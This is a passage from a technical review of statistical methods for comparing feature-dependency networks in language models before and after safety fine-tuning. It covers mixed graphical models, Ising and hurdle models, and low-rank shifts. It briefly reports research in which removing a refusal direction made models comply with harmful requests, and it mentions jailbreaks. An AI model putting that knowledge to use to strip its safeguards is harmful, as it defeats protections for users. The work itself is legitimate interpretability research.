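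Overmann, Grabert and Kacprowski (2026), in *Benchmarking precision matrix estimation methods for differential co-expression network analysis*, found similar disagreement among methods that estimate each network separately. They fitted 14 estimators to simulated data, subtracted the resulting partial correlations and checked how many of the largest true differences each estimator recovered. In the main setting, with 100 nodes and 50 samples, three estimators returned networks with no edges, so they found no differences. As the sample grew to 100, the two estimators that became best at recovering a single network remained among the worst at finding differences. On real data from patients with and without COVID-19, four of the estimators each produced a list of 200 changed edges, and the lists overlapped little. These results are evidence against trusting any single subtraction, but they don't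 rank the methods above because the study includes no direct estimator or test of the difference.

### Why a change in one hub is hard to see

The star setting matters for safety fine-tuning because the change would look much the same if a refusal feature stopped depending on many others. Plaksienko and colleagues found that the methods generally do better when the two distributions are further apart, but hubs were an exception. In some star settings, the methods did much worse than in the other two settings, even though the distributions were just as far apart. They point out that most methods implicitly assume that edges are spread evenly across the network.

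A simpler reason is that a hub's edges must be weak. If its neighbours are linked only through the hub, the squares of its partial correlations must add up to less than 1, because the neighbours can't explain more than all of its variance. The hub in one of the star settings had 56 edges. If they were equally strong, each partial correlation would be below 0.134. With 400 independent samples per group, the loss of such an edge is at most 1.9 standard errors from zero, well below the 3.7 or 4.7 needed above. With 2,000 samples it could reach 4.2, which fits their finding that the test of precision entries improved considerably at 1,000 and 2,000 samples. With 9,200 it could reach 9, so a language model may provide enough data to detect the loss of a hub by testing each edge separately. Detecting a hub whose edges only weaken would take more data.

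One remedy is to add up the evidence for each node. In the example, if nothing has changed, the squares of the hub's 199 test statistics should add up to about 199, with a standard deviation of about 20. Losing 56 edges at 1.9 standard errors each adds about 200 to that total, or ten standard deviations, even though no single edge would pass its own test. These figures treat the statistics as independent, so a real analysis should compare the total with totals from swapped labels. Shojaie describes the same trade-off in tests of whole covariance matrices, where sums of squares are better at detecting many weak changes and the largest entry is better at detecting a few strong ones.

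The node-based penalty mentioned earlier uses this idea. Tsai and colleagues explain that it writes the difference as V + Vᵀ and penalises the size of each column of V as a whole, so all of a node's changes tend to enter the estimate together. However, the method still estimates both networks and penalises their entries, so it may work poorly if either is dense.

### Which method for which purpose

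None of these comparisons covers the case an analyst of activations is likely to face, which has a few hundred nodes, thousands of effective samples, paired data and dependencies that change mainly in strength. A sensible first step in that case is to subtract the two plain inverse covariance matrices and divide each entry of the difference by its standard error, estimated by resampling prompts. The D-trace estimator becomes more useful as the number of nodes approaches the effective sample size, because the plain inverses are then too noisy. It is also good for producing a short list of candidates for intervention.

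A claim about a particular edge needs a test. Tests of precision entries and partial correlations suit claims that an edge changed in strength, and DCA suits the narrower claim that a feature gained or lost a neighbour. The fused graphical lasso is still useful when the analyst wants to see both networks as well as the difference, but the edges it lists as changed need checking with one of the other methods.

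An analyst can combine the two approaches by using the D-trace estimator on half of the prompts and testing only the pairs it selects on the other half. With 50 candidates instead of 44,850 pairs, the cut-off for avoiding any false change falls from 4.9 standard errors to 3.3. Halving the data makes each standard error about 1.4 times as large, which cancels most of that gain. The split is still worthwhile because the p-values come from prompts that were not used to choose the pairs.

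## Handling discrete, continuous and mostly-zero variables

The estimators described so far treat every node as a continuous number, but several variables in a study of safety fine-tuning are discrete, including the category of a prompt, such as harmful or harmless, and whether the model refuses or complies. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts, and this choice is also discrete. An SAE feature is either on or off for each token.

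An SAE feature is a mixed variable because it is either on or off, and it has a size when it is on. A feature for explosives might be on for 1 per cent of tokens, with values between 2 and 10, and zero on the rest. Fine-tuning could make two features come on together less often, or it could leave that rate unchanged and weaken the relation between their sizes. A covariance combines these two changes into one number.

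### One model for both kinds of variable

Lee and Hastie (2013), in *Learning the Structure of Mixed Graphical Models*, extend the Gaussian graphical model to include discrete nodes. With x for the continuous variables and y for the discrete ones, the density is proportional to

exp( −½ Σ_st β_st x_s x_t + Σ_s α_s x_s + Σ_sj ρ_sj(y_j) x_s + Σ_rj φ_rj(y_r, y_j) ).

The model has three kinds of edge:

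- Between two continuous variables, the edge is a single number, β_st, which is the familiar precision entry.
- Between a continuous and a discrete variable, it is a list, ρ_sj, with one number for each state of the discrete variable.
- Between two discrete variables, it is a table, φ_rj, with one number for each combination of states.

An edge is missing only if all its numbers are zero.

In an earlier example, two unrelated features correlated only because both averaged higher on harmful prompts, and the correlation rose when fine-tuning widened that gap from two standard deviations to three. If prompt type is a node in this model, the two features share no edge at either checkpoint. The real change appears on each feature's edge with prompt type, where the difference between the edge's two numbers goes from 2 to 3.

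Maximum likelihood is impractical here because the normalising constant sums over every combination of discrete states, and 30 binary variables already have more than a billion combinations. The distribution of one variable given the others is much simpler. For a continuous variable it is a linear regression with variance 1/β_ss and mean

(α_s + Σ_j ρ_sj(y_j) − Σ_{t≠s} β_st x_t) / β_ss.

The conditional distribution of a discrete variable given all the others is a logistic regression. Lee and Hastie multiply the conditional distributions of all the variables together to get the pseudolikelihood, and they prove that maximising it is a convex problem. Each edge appears in two regressions, and the pseudolikelihood makes both use the same parameters. An analyst could also run the regressions separately, as in neighbourhood selection, and reconcile the two estimates for each edge. In the experiments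 in *Selective Inference and Learning Mixed Graphical Models* (Lee, 2015), the pseudolikelihood seemed to overfit less with 100 samples, but the two approaches performed very similarly with 10,000. Either approach should work with the sample sizes available from language models.

The penalty is

λ ( Σ |β_st| + Σ ‖ρ_sj‖ + Σ ‖φ_rj‖ ),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. This is a group penalty, so it sets all the numbers of an edge to zero together or none of them.

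Edges with more parameters have more opportunities to fit noise. If two layers each send every token to one of 64 experts, the edge between their choices has 4,096 parameters, while an edge between two neurons has one. Lee tested which kind of edge enters the model first when no variables are related. Each of the three kinds should come first a third of the time, but with equal penalties the shares were highly unbalanced. Penalty weights computed by simulation brought the shares close to a third. Without these weights, an analyst could conclude that fine-tuning mainly affected one kind of edge when the penalty merely favours that kind.

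### When a discrete variable changes a link

In Lee and Hastie's model, a discrete variable such as prompt type can shift the average of a continuous variable, but it cannot change the link between two continuous variables, because the precision matrix β is the same for every prompt type. The model therefore cannot represent a plausible effect in which a harmfulness feature and a refusal feature are closely linked on harmful prompts but unrelated on ordinary text.

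Cheng, Li and colleagues (2016), in *High-Dimensional Mixed Graphical Models*, allow for this. If z_j are binary variables, the precision matrix of the continuous ones is

Φ_0 + Σ_j Φ_j z_j.

Φ_0 describes the links when every binary variable is 0, and Φ_j describes how they change when z_j is 1. If z marks harmful prompts, and the entry for two features is 0 in Φ_0 and −0.5 in Φ_z, the features are linked only on harmful prompts. To capture these changes, the linear regression for a continuous variable also includes the product of each binary variable and every other continuous variable, and the logistic regression for a binary variable also includes products of pairs of continuous variables.

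The extra flexibility requires many more parameters. With 300 continuous and ten binary variables, Lee and Hastie's model needs 47,895 parameters for its edges, and the model of Cheng and colleagues adds another 448,500. The graph is also harder to read, because an entry of Φ_j involves three variables and therefore draws all three edges among them. Three ordinary links could produce the same triangle, so the analyst has to check the parameters to tell the two cases apart. Because edges share these entries, the group penalty is also slow to compute, so Cheng and colleagues replace it with an ordinary lasso that penalises the shared parameters twice as heavily.

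With only three prompt types and plenty of tokens, estimating a separate network for each type is simpler and makes fewer assumptions. The larger model is useful when there are many binary variables, since ten of them divide the data into 1,024 groups.

### On and off states

If every node is binary, Lee and Hastie's model becomes the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. With x_s equal to 1 when feature s is on and 0 when it is off, the probability of a pattern is proportional to

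exp( Σ_s θ_s x_s + Σ_{s<t} θ_st x_s x_t ).

The field θ_s affects how often feature s is on. The coupling θ_st is the log odds ratio between features s and t when all the others are held fixed. An edge means that θ_st isn't zero, so the odds that one feature is on depend on whether the other is on.

Suppose a network has only two features. Each is on for 1,000 of 100,000 tokens at both checkpoints, and fine-tuning halves the number of tokens on which the two features are on together.

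| State | Base tokens | Tuned tokens | Tuned ÷ base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | 200 | 100 | 0.500 |
| Only the first on | 800 | 900 | 1.125 |
| Only the second on | 800 | 900 | 1.125 |
| Neither on | 98,200 | 98,100 | 0.999 |

At the base checkpoint the odds ratio is 200 × 98,200 / (800 × 800), or 30.7, and its logarithm is 3.42. At the tuned checkpoint the odds ratio is 12.1 and its logarithm is 2.49, so the coupling falls by 0.93. The ordinary correlation of the on/off states falls from 0.19 to 0.09.

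Couplings have an advantage over correlations because they don't depend on how often the features are on. If fine-tuning made both features ten times as common and left the coupling at 3.42, their correlation would rise from 0.19 to 0.55.

*Rethinking Group Differences in Psychopathology Networks* (2026) uses this distinction to compare psychiatric symptoms in a lower-risk and a higher-risk group. It fits some models in which only the interactions between symptoms differ between the groups, and others in which only the symptoms' activation levels differ. Letting the activation levels differ explained the group difference better, although neither kind of change explained all of it. The same comparison would be useful for two checkpoints, because it shows whether an apparent change in dependencies is mostly a change in how often features are active.

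### When the inverse covariance still works

The inverse covariance of the on/off states sometimes gives the same graph as an Ising model, without the need to fit a logistic regression for each node. Loh and Wainwright (2013) show in *Structure estimation for discrete graphical models* that this works if the graph is a tree or is made of fully connected groups that overlap in at most one node. The chain from A to B to C is a tree, so its on/off version still has a zero entry for A and C. Even in other graphs, the entry for two nodes is zero if removing some single node would disconnect them.

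For most other graphs the method fails, however much data one has. The simplest case is a ring of four features. Suppose each has a field of −4 and a coupling of 3 with each neighbour, which makes it on for about 5 per cent of tokens. The inverse covariance gives neighbours a partial correlation of 0.35, but it also gives opposite features, which share no edge, a partial correlation of 0.036. That is more than twice the cut-off of 0.015 that the extended BIC implied for 300 nodes and 100,000 independent tokens.

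This error can also look like an effect of fine-tuning. If the fields rose from −4 to −3 and the couplings stayed the same, each feature would be on half the time and the false partial correlation would be exactly zero. An analyst would report that fine-tuning had removed an edge, when it had only changed how often the features were on.

Loh and Wainwright show that adding products of features as extra variables can correct the inverse covariance. In the ring, adding the product of one opposite pair makes the entry for the other pair zero. Choosing the right products requires knowing the graph, so their general method uses every product of up to d features, where d is the largest number of neighbours a node can have. With 300 nodes and d = 3, each regression would have about 4.5 million predictors. Logistic regressions on the features themselves need much less computation and are correct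 as long as the dependence involves only pairs.

### One concept spread over several features

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, fitted Ising models to SAE features. They argue that Gaussian methods would give inconsistent graphs because the features are sparse and never negative. They recorded only whether each feature was on, fitted the couplings by pseudolikelihood, and set the penalty with the extended BIC. (They coded the states as −1 and 1, which makes each coupling a quarter of the log odds ratio.)

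Their interest was in concepts with a range of values, such as temperatures or days of the week. A language model often represents such a concept along a curve, and an SAE may divide the curve among several features. The signs of the couplings depend on how it does so:

- If the same few features are on for every value, their couplings are positive.
- If each feature covers its own part of the range, such as one for Monday and one for Tuesday, they are rarely on together and their couplings are negative. Bhalla and colleagues call this "shattering".
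- If many features cover overlapping parts, the signs are mixed. They call this "dilution", and it was the usual pattern in the SAEs they trained on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B.

A negative coupling therefore doesn't show that one feature suppresses another. For example, an SAE might have one feature for requests about weapons and another for requests about malware. Their coupling could be negative even though both belong to one concept of harm. A change in that coupling might reflect how the concept is divided between them.

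Whether such a coupling is detectable depends on which other nodes the network includes. Suppose a broad feature is on for 1,000 of 100,000 tokens, and two narrow features are each on for a different half of those 1,000. If the narrow features were independent among tokens where the broad feature is on, we would expect 250 joint activations, so finding none is decisive evidence of dependence. If the network omits the broad feature, the expected number under independence is only 2.5 across the whole dataset, and finding none would happen by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

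Bhalla and colleagues tested the approach on artificial data containing 48 known curves and surfaces. The Ising couplings grouped features by their true source most clearly when the SAE used an intermediate number of active features. They then took the top three Llama features for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature) and compared five measures of similarity. Ising couplings and the co-activation rate (how often features were on together) separated the concepts best, while decoder similarity and ordinary correlation failed to separate them. This test used only nine features, and the co-activation rate did as well as the couplings even though it doesn't account for the other features. The result therefore supports using on/off states more than it supports using conditional dependence.

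On a full dictionary of 32,768 features, the couplings recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. They also revealed a group the researchers had not known about, which related to measurement error in science. The study doesn't compare checkpoints.

The theory behind reading edges from couplings requires every combination of states to be possible. An SAE that keeps exactly 64 features on for each token violates this requirement, because the states of all the other features determine the last one. Routing each token to exactly two experts causes the same problem. BatchTopK, which the Llama dictionary used, fixes the number of active features only across a batch, so the number can vary from token to token. A network of a few hundred features also avoids the exact constraint because it leaves out most of the dictionary.

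### Keeping the sizes as well

The Ising model ignores how large a feature is when it is on. Adding the size to Lee and Hastie's model as a separate node wouldn't work, because the size is always zero when the feature is off, so the on/off node and the size node partly determine each other.

Hurdle models treat the state and the size as parts of one node. McDavid, Gottardo and colleagues (2016), in *Graphical Models for Zero-Inflated Single Cell Gene Expression*, developed one for measurements of single cells, in which many genes show no activity. If v holds the on/off states and y the sizes, the logarithm of the density is

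vᵀGv + vᵀHy − ½ yᵀKy − constant.

Each pair of features a and b has four parameters. Of these, g_ab links their on/off states, k_ab links their sizes, and h_ab and h_ba each link one feature's state to the other's size. The pair has no edge only if all four are zero, so an edge means that the state or size of one feature depends on the state or size of the other, given the remaining features.

This tells us more about how an edge changed. If two features come on together less often, the change should appear mainly in g_ab, while if their sizes stop rising together, it should appear mainly in k_ab. The separation isn't perfect, because k_ab affects a feature's expected size, which in this model also affects the odds that the feature is on.

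McDavid and colleagues fit separate regressions with a group penalty on each edge's four numbers. Since odds and sizes have different units, they weight the numbers by how precisely the data determine them, and this weighting greatly improved the results. On data simulated from the full hurdle model, their method could find more edges than the other methods at the same false discovery rate. When only the on/off states mattered, logistic regression did better because it didn't have to estimate three unnecessary numbers per edge.

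They also found that a Gaussian network can mostly reflect on/off states. In data on 65 genes in 465 human immune cells, the Gaussian network of the raw values resembled the on/off network, because the non-zero values were far from zero but varied little. The dissimilarity between the two networks was 0.39, on a scale where the most different pairs of networks scored 1. After the researchers centred the data, the Gaussian network's dissimilarity from the on/off network rose to 1, and it moved closer to the hurdle network, with a dissimilarity of 0.65. A Gaussian network of SAE features could behave the same way, so it is worth checking how much each feature's size varies when it is on.

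The model assumes that non-zero values are Gaussian, which suited the gene data because they were on a logarithmic scale and roughly symmetric. Non-zero SAE activations are positive and may be skewed, so taking their logarithm is a sensible first step before using the model.

### Treating zeros as hidden values

*Sparse semiparametric canonical correlation analysis for data of mixed types* (Yoon, Carroll and Gaynanova, 2018) treats a zero as a continuous value that fell below a threshold. Many SAE encoders produce zeros in exactly this way.

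Their model, a truncated Gaussian copula, assumes that the hidden variables would be jointly Gaussian after a suitable increasing transformation of each one. The ordinary Gaussian copula, which underlies the rank method for extreme activations, makes the same assumption about the observed values. *A Comparison of Zero-Inflated Models for Modern Biomedical Data* (2024) notes that the ordinary copula is not valid for data with many zeros, because it requires continuous variables. The truncated version estimates the hidden correlations as follows.

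1. For each pair of features, compute Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of tokens and counts how often the two features put them in the same order, minus how often they put them in opposite orders.
2. Estimate each threshold from the share of zeros. If a feature is off for 99 per cent of tokens, its threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. (One line in Yoon and colleagues' summary of the steps uses the share of non-zeros, which would reverse the sign.)
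3. Find the hidden correlation that would produce the observed tau with those thresholds. There is only one solution, but it has to be found numerically.
4. Adjust the matrix of correlations to remove negative eigenvalues.

The analyst can then use this matrix in any method that starts from a covariance matrix, such as the graphical lasso or the D-trace estimator. For the two features in the table, the hidden correlation estimated from the counts alone fell from 0.62 to 0.44.

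An edge in this model means that two hidden variables are dependent given all the other hidden variables, which differs from dependence between the observed features. For example, if the hidden variables form a chain from A to B to C, the observed A and C remain related when B is off, because an observed zero doesn't show how far below the threshold the hidden B was. *Bayesian Posterior Learning of Mixed Graphical Models* (Guo, Beskos and De Iorio, 2026) extends this approach to discrete variables and notes that the approach assumes the hidden structure represents the observed one.

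The model is also harder to justify for rare features. Yoon and colleagues' guarantee requires the thresholds to stay within a fixed bound. A feature that is on for 0.44 per cent of tokens, the average for the most reproducible features in Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs, has a threshold of 2.6 standard deviations. The model relies on the Gaussian assumption to describe the other 99.56 per cent of tokens.

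Unlike a biologist, someone studying a language model can look at the hidden variable directly, because it is the weighted sum before the threshold. They can compare the rank correlation of those sums with the copula estimate. If the two differ, a single correlation can't describe both the common low values and the rare high ones, and the Ising or hurdle model is safer.

### Estimating the change directly

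The D-trace loss needs a covariance matrix, so it can't estimate a change in Ising or hurdle parameters. Liu, Quinn and colleagues (2013), in *Direct Learning of Sparse Changes in Markov Networks by Density Ratio Estimation*, offer a method that can. Let p be the distribution at the tuned checkpoint and q the one at the base checkpoint. If both have the same form, their ratio depends only on the difference between their parameters, δ:

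p(x) / q(x) = exp( Σ_st δ_st · f(x_s, x_t) ) / N(δ).

The functions in f describe each pair of features. For an Ising model, f contains the product of the two states. For a hurdle model, it contains the four products of one feature's state or size with the other's. The sum also needs terms for single features, because without them a change in how often a feature is on would appear as a change in its edges.

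The normalising constants of p and q, which are each impractical to compute, combine into N(δ). This is simply the average of the exponential over the base distribution, so the base tokens can estimate it. The method chooses the δ that maximises

(average over tuned tokens of Σ δ·f) − log (average over base tokens of exp(Σ δ·f)),

minus a penalty that sets most pairs to zero. In effect, it looks for the simplest way to reweight the base tokens so that they resemble the tuned ones.

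The last column of the earlier table contains these weights. The logarithm of 0.500 × 0.999 / (1.125 × 1.125) is −0.93, the same change in coupling as before. As with the D-trace estimator, only the change needs to be sparse.

The method is less reliable when the checkpoints differ too much. If two features are never on together at the base checkpoint, there are no tokens to reweight, and without a penalty the estimate would be infinite. A few tokens can also dominate the average of an exponential. *Support Consistency of Direct Sparse-Change Learning in Markov Networks* (2014) proves that the method finds the right changes when the ratio has no upper limit, but the proof requires the base sample to grow as the square of the tuned sample. A study that runs both checkpoints on the same text has samples of equal size, so it does not meet this requirement. The requirement may be stricter than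 necessary for on/off features, because their ratio does have an upper limit.

Another option is to make the checkpoint a variable in the model. *Moderated Network Models* (2018) adds terms that let one variable change the link between two others. *Estimating group differences in network models using moderation analysis* (Haslbeck, 2021) uses group membership as that variable. For two checkpoints, the analyst puts all the activations in one dataset, with a column that is 0 for the base checkpoint and 1 for the tuned one. Each node's regression includes the other nodes, the checkpoint, and the product of the checkpoint and each of the other nodes. The coefficient on a product is the change in the link between those two nodes from the base checkpoint to the tuned one. For the two features in the table, it is again −0.93.

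Haslbeck's method works for Gaussian, Ising and mixed models, and it can compare more than two checkpoints at once. It is available in the R package *mgm*. *Changes in the network structure of mental health after a multicomponent positive psychology intervention in adolescents* used the package to compare an intervention group with a control group on six measures.

Each link appears in two regressions, and the rule for combining them affects which changes are reported. In the chain of three features, fine-tuning changes only the B–C link, but the coefficient on A in the regression for B also rises, as shown earlier. The coefficient on B in the regression for A stays at 0.6. The AND rule requires a change in both regressions, so it correctly reports only B–C. The OR rule would also report A–B, because it requires a change in only one regression.

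Moderated network models usually include a penalty that can shrink real changes to zero, so finding no change is weak evidence that none occurred. *Cross-modal conditional associations between psychometric and polysomnographic indicators in sleep center patients* tested whether the severity of sleep apnoea changed a network of 16 other measures in 318 patients. The penalised model kept none of the possible changes, so its networks for low, average and high severity were identical. With so few patients, the method could easily have missed real differences.

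### How often two features must be on together

The standard error of a log odds ratio is roughly the square root of the summed reciprocals of the four counts. For the features in the table, it is 0.087 at the base checkpoint and 0.111 at the tuned one. If all the tokens were independent, the drop of 0.93 would have a standard error of 0.141 and lie 6.6 standard errors from zero, well beyond the 4.9 needed to avoid any false change among 300 nodes. But tokens from the same prompt are related, and if this made the standard error 3.3 times as large, as in an earlier example, the drop would be only two standard errors from zero. Resampling whole prompts gives the right standard error and also accounts for the pairing between checkpoints.

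Now suppose each feature is on for only 10 of the 100,000 tokens, and joint activations fall from 2 to 1. The log odds ratio still drops by 0.93, but the standard error is 1.40, so the change is 0.7 standard errors from zero. Even if the features were on together in all 10 tokens at the base checkpoint and in none at the tuned one, an exact test would give a p-value of about 1 in 92,000. That is too large when testing 44,850 pairs, which requires a p-value of about 1 in 900,000.

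The number of joint activations matters far more than the total number of tokens. To detect this halving at 4.9 standard errors, the features need to be on together about 110 times at the base checkpoint. If they overlap as much as those in the table, detecting it would take about 125,000 independent tokens for features that are on for 0.44 per cent of tokens, and about 5.5 million for features that are on once in 10,000 tokens.

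An analyst can reduce this problem by collecting extra tokens on which one chosen feature is on. In an Ising model, this changes only that feature's field and leaves every coupling unchanged, although correlations can change. The analyst has to select tokens using each checkpoint's own activations, so the two sets of tokens will differ and the benefit of pairing is lost. The selection also has to depend on only one feature at a time. Keeping tokens on which at least one of two features is on would create a negative coupling between them, because whenever one was off, the other would have to be on.

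## When fine-tuning moves activations along a few directions

Direct estimators of the difference assume that fine-tuning changes few edges, but safety training may change many. It could simply push the activations on harmful requests in one direction, which can change every edge slightly even if no feature's relation to any other has changed.

### A shift on one class of prompts

Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector δ to the features on a fraction q of prompts, such as the harmful ones, and changes nothing else. A feature vector x becomes x + zδ, where z is 1 on harmful prompts and 0 on the rest. The variance of z is q(1 − q). If the two classes had the same covariances and averages before the shift, the pooled covariance matrix goes from Σ to

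Σ + q(1 − q)δδᵀ.

The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse of a matrix after an addition of this kind. With c = q(1 − q), the new precision matrix is

Ω − c(Ωδ)(Ωδ)ᵀ / (1 + cδᵀΩδ).

The subtracted matrix has rank one, so all its rows are multiples of a single vector. Its entry for features i and j is proportional to the product of the ith and jth entries of Ωδ, so every pair changes unless Ωδ has zero entries.

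If four independent features each have variance 1, half the prompts are harmful, and δ is (1, 1, 1, 1), then c is 0.25 and δᵀΩδ is 4. The formula therefore subtracts 0.25/2 = 0.125 from every entry of the identity matrix. The diagonal entries become 0.875 and the off-diagonal entries become −0.125, which gives each pair of features a partial correlation of 0.14. All six possible edges appear in the graph, although the features are still independent within each class of prompt.

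The prompt class acts here as an omitted common cause, so the false edges get weaker as the network grows. With p such features, each partial correlation is c/(1 + c(p − 1)). For 200 features, that is about 0.005 for each of 19,900 new edges. An analyst would need about 1.8 million independent tokens per checkpoint to put one of these edges 4.7 standard errors from zero, the cut-off for avoiding any false change among 200 nodes. If pairing gave the two estimates a correlation of 0.95, about 91,000 tokens per checkpoint would be enough.

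A smaller sample can be more misleading than no result. With 9,200 effective tokens and the same pairing, each change is 1.5 standard errors from zero on average, so about 13 of the 19,900 would pass the cut-off by chance. The analyst would see a sparse differential network whose edges were determined by noise. The D-trace estimator does no better. With unlimited data and every feature scaled to variance 1, it reports no edges if λ is at least 0.2 and all 19,900 if λ is smaller.

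Harmful prompts usually have a different average activation from other prompts even at the base checkpoint. If that difference is μ, the covariance changes by c[(μ + δ)(μ + δ)ᵀ − μμᵀ], which has rank two at most. A shift that affects every prompt equally doesn't change the activation covariance, because c is zero when q is 1, but it can still change the covariances of SAE features by pushing some of them over their thresholds. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes something close to such a constant shift. In 33 models fine-tuned on narrow topics, the average shift over the first few tokens of unrelated web text revealed the topic of the training data. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of this bias, so broad safety training may not produce it.

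### Removing the false edges

The two earlier remedies for pooled prompts, analysing each class separately and adding class as a node, also remove these false edges. When class is a node, the change appears instead in the edges between class and the features.

| | 4 features | 200 features |
|---|---|---|
| Edges among features, pooled prompts | 6 | 19,900 |
| Partial correlation of each | 0.14 | 0.005 |
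| Edges among features, with class as a node | 0 | 0 |
| Edges between class and features | 4 | 200 |
| Partial correlation of each | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Distance between the classes along δ, in standard deviations | 2 | 14 |

The class edges are also much easier to detect. With 200 of them to test in one network, about 2,700 independent tokens are enough for a partial correlation of 0.07 to exceed the cut-off. In the last row, the two classes are 14 standard deviations apart when we add up the features, even though the change is nearly invisible in any one edge.

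Both remedies depend on having the right labels. Suppose the shift affects only the 90 per cent of harmful prompts that the model classifies as harmful. Within the harmful class, c is then 0.09 instead of 0. The false partial correlations fall from 0.14 to 0.07 with four features, but with 200 they barely change, from 0.0049 to 0.0048. Using the model's own refusals as the label instead creates edges among the features, because it holds fixed a common effect of those features.

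### A low-rank change to the weights

The same algebra covers a change in the weights. Suppose a layer computes h = Wx and fine-tuning adds the rank-one matrix uvᵀ to W. The output becomes h + us, where s = vᵀx is a single number computed from the layer's input. If k is the vector of covariances between h and s, then

Σ² = Σ¹ + kuᵀ + ukᵀ + var(s)uuᵀ.

This change has rank two at most, and an update of rank r gives a change of rank 2r at most. The equation Σ¹ΔΣ² = Σ² − Σ¹ carries this over to the network. Multiplying by an invertible matrix doesn't alter rank, so Δ has exactly the same rank as the change in covariance. It is usually dense as well. (These results hold for the weighted sums before an SAE's threshold. The threshold itself can raise the rank.)

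The shift on harmful prompts is the special case in which s is 1 on harmful prompts and 0 on the others. One possible remedy, which needs no labels, is to include s in the network as a node. With s held fixed, the two checkpoints' outputs differ only by a constant, so the precision entries among the features are the same at both checkpoints and only the entries that involve s change. Anyone with both sets of weights can read v from the update and compute s on every token. The match is exact for one linear layer whose input hasn't changed, and only if the chosen features don't already determine s. If every layer has changed, it is at best approximate.

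### Does safety training work this way?

The idea that a single direction controls refusal comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues' *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). In 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, they subtracted the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. Removing the direction of this difference from the residual stream at every layer and token made the models comply with many harmful requests. Adding the difference at one layer made them refuse harmless requests, including a question about the benefits of yoga.

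Later findings are more complicated. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two of them, that whole families of directions can control refusal and that harmfulness has a direction separate from refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions with missing information. Most pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the direction for any one kind turned at most 14 per cent of refusals into answers, while removing a direction computed from all 11 kinds turned 81 per cent. Adding any of the 11 directions produced similar refusal rates, but at the reported strengths the models refused nearly all requests, including harmless ones, so the rates had little room to differ.

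If safety training moves each kind of refused prompt along its own direction, the rank of the change in covariance is about the number of kinds of prompt, and controlling for a harmful/harmless label won't remove all of the change. Joad and colleagues also found a core of SAE features that many kinds of refusal share. If a network includes this core, a whole block of its edges could change together.

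These comparisons are between prompts within one model, so they don't show what fine-tuning changed. Joad and colleagues cite evidence that base models already refuse some requests and that refusal directions carry over to base models. There is a theoretical reason to expect a shared shift, at least from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *MetaSteer* (2026) describes DPO's effect as adding a roughly fixed direction to the final hidden state. The argument applies at the token where the two answers first diverge, and different prompts share the direction only if they involve similar pairs of tokens. Refusals often start with the same few words, so this condition may hold better for safety training than for most uses of DPO.

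In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and fitted the linear map that best turned the old activations into the new ones. They counted how many directions accounted for most of the difference between this map and one that leaves activations unchanged. After supervised fine-tuning, one direction was enough in each of the first ten layers. The number peaked around layer 20 and returned to one at the last layer. After DPO, it kept rising to the last layer. The leading direction predicted refusal well in later layers, and directions that accounted for less of the difference responded to features such as role-play and hypothetical framing. The count weights all input directions equally, although activations vary more along some than others,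 so the number of directions that matter on real prompts may differ.

The shift also seems to depend on the type of prompt. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) reports that safety training moved activations on unsafe prompts out of the space they had previously occupied. This effect was stronger than on safe prompts, and it grew in deeper layers. In Chopra's safety-trained model, however, one direction dominated the drift only in the early layers, so a single shift describes those layers better than the late ones.

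Evidence from the weights is harder to use. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts each weight update to a chosen rank. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, found that rank one was enough to make a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model refuse harmful requests. But when they trained all the weights without this restriction, the updates in most layers had a stable rank of about 40 to 100. (Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value.) So a low-rank update is sufficient for safety training, but ordinary training doesn't produce one. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that LoRA safety updates have exactly as many non-negligible singular values as the chosen rank, but this reflects LoRA's rank restriction more than the effect of safety training.

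*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) examined public models trained with reinforcement learning or preference methods. The training left 68.5 to 96 per cent of the parameters unchanged, but the updates had nearly full rank, 99.8 per cent of the maximum for one 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO. Rank counts small and large singular values equally, so a few directions could still account for most of an update. Even a high-rank update can move activations along only a few directions if the prompts produce inputs to the updated weights that span few directions.

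The directions that alignment changes most may not be specific to safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, studied five Llama and Qwen models. They took the main directions of the weight change from alignment and kept only the part of later fine-tuning updates that lay along them. Harmful and useful updates had similar shares of their size in these directions, whereas harmful updates should have stood out if the directions encoded safety. The directions also amplified both harmful and useful behaviour, though the amplification looks modest. When they kept three quarters of the directions in Llama 3.2 1B, harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 was 3.66 for the leading directions and 3.55 for a random choice.

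They also compared the directions along which activations were largest on 5,000 mathematics problems and on two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts. The directions for the two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with those for mathematics. This is weaker evidence than the title suggests, because two sets of points can span the same directions and still lie far apart along one of them. Cao and colleagues' linear probes did separate harmful from harmless requests. Fine-tuning may still act along a few directions that ordinary tasks also use. If so, deleting a supposed safety subspace from the activations before estimating the network would delete ordinary dependencies along with the false edges.

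None of these studies estimates a differential network, so the assumption that safety training changes few edges remains untested, and it is probably false when prompts are pooled.

### Splitting the difference into edges and directions

If both kinds of change are present, an analyst can try to estimate them together. *Estimating Differential Latent Variable Graphical Models with Applications to Brain Connectivity* (Na, Kolar and Koyejo, 2019) writes the difference as Δ = S + R, where S is sparse and R has low rank. Chandrasekaran and colleagues split a single network this way, but Na, Kolar and Koyejo require only the difference to have this form.

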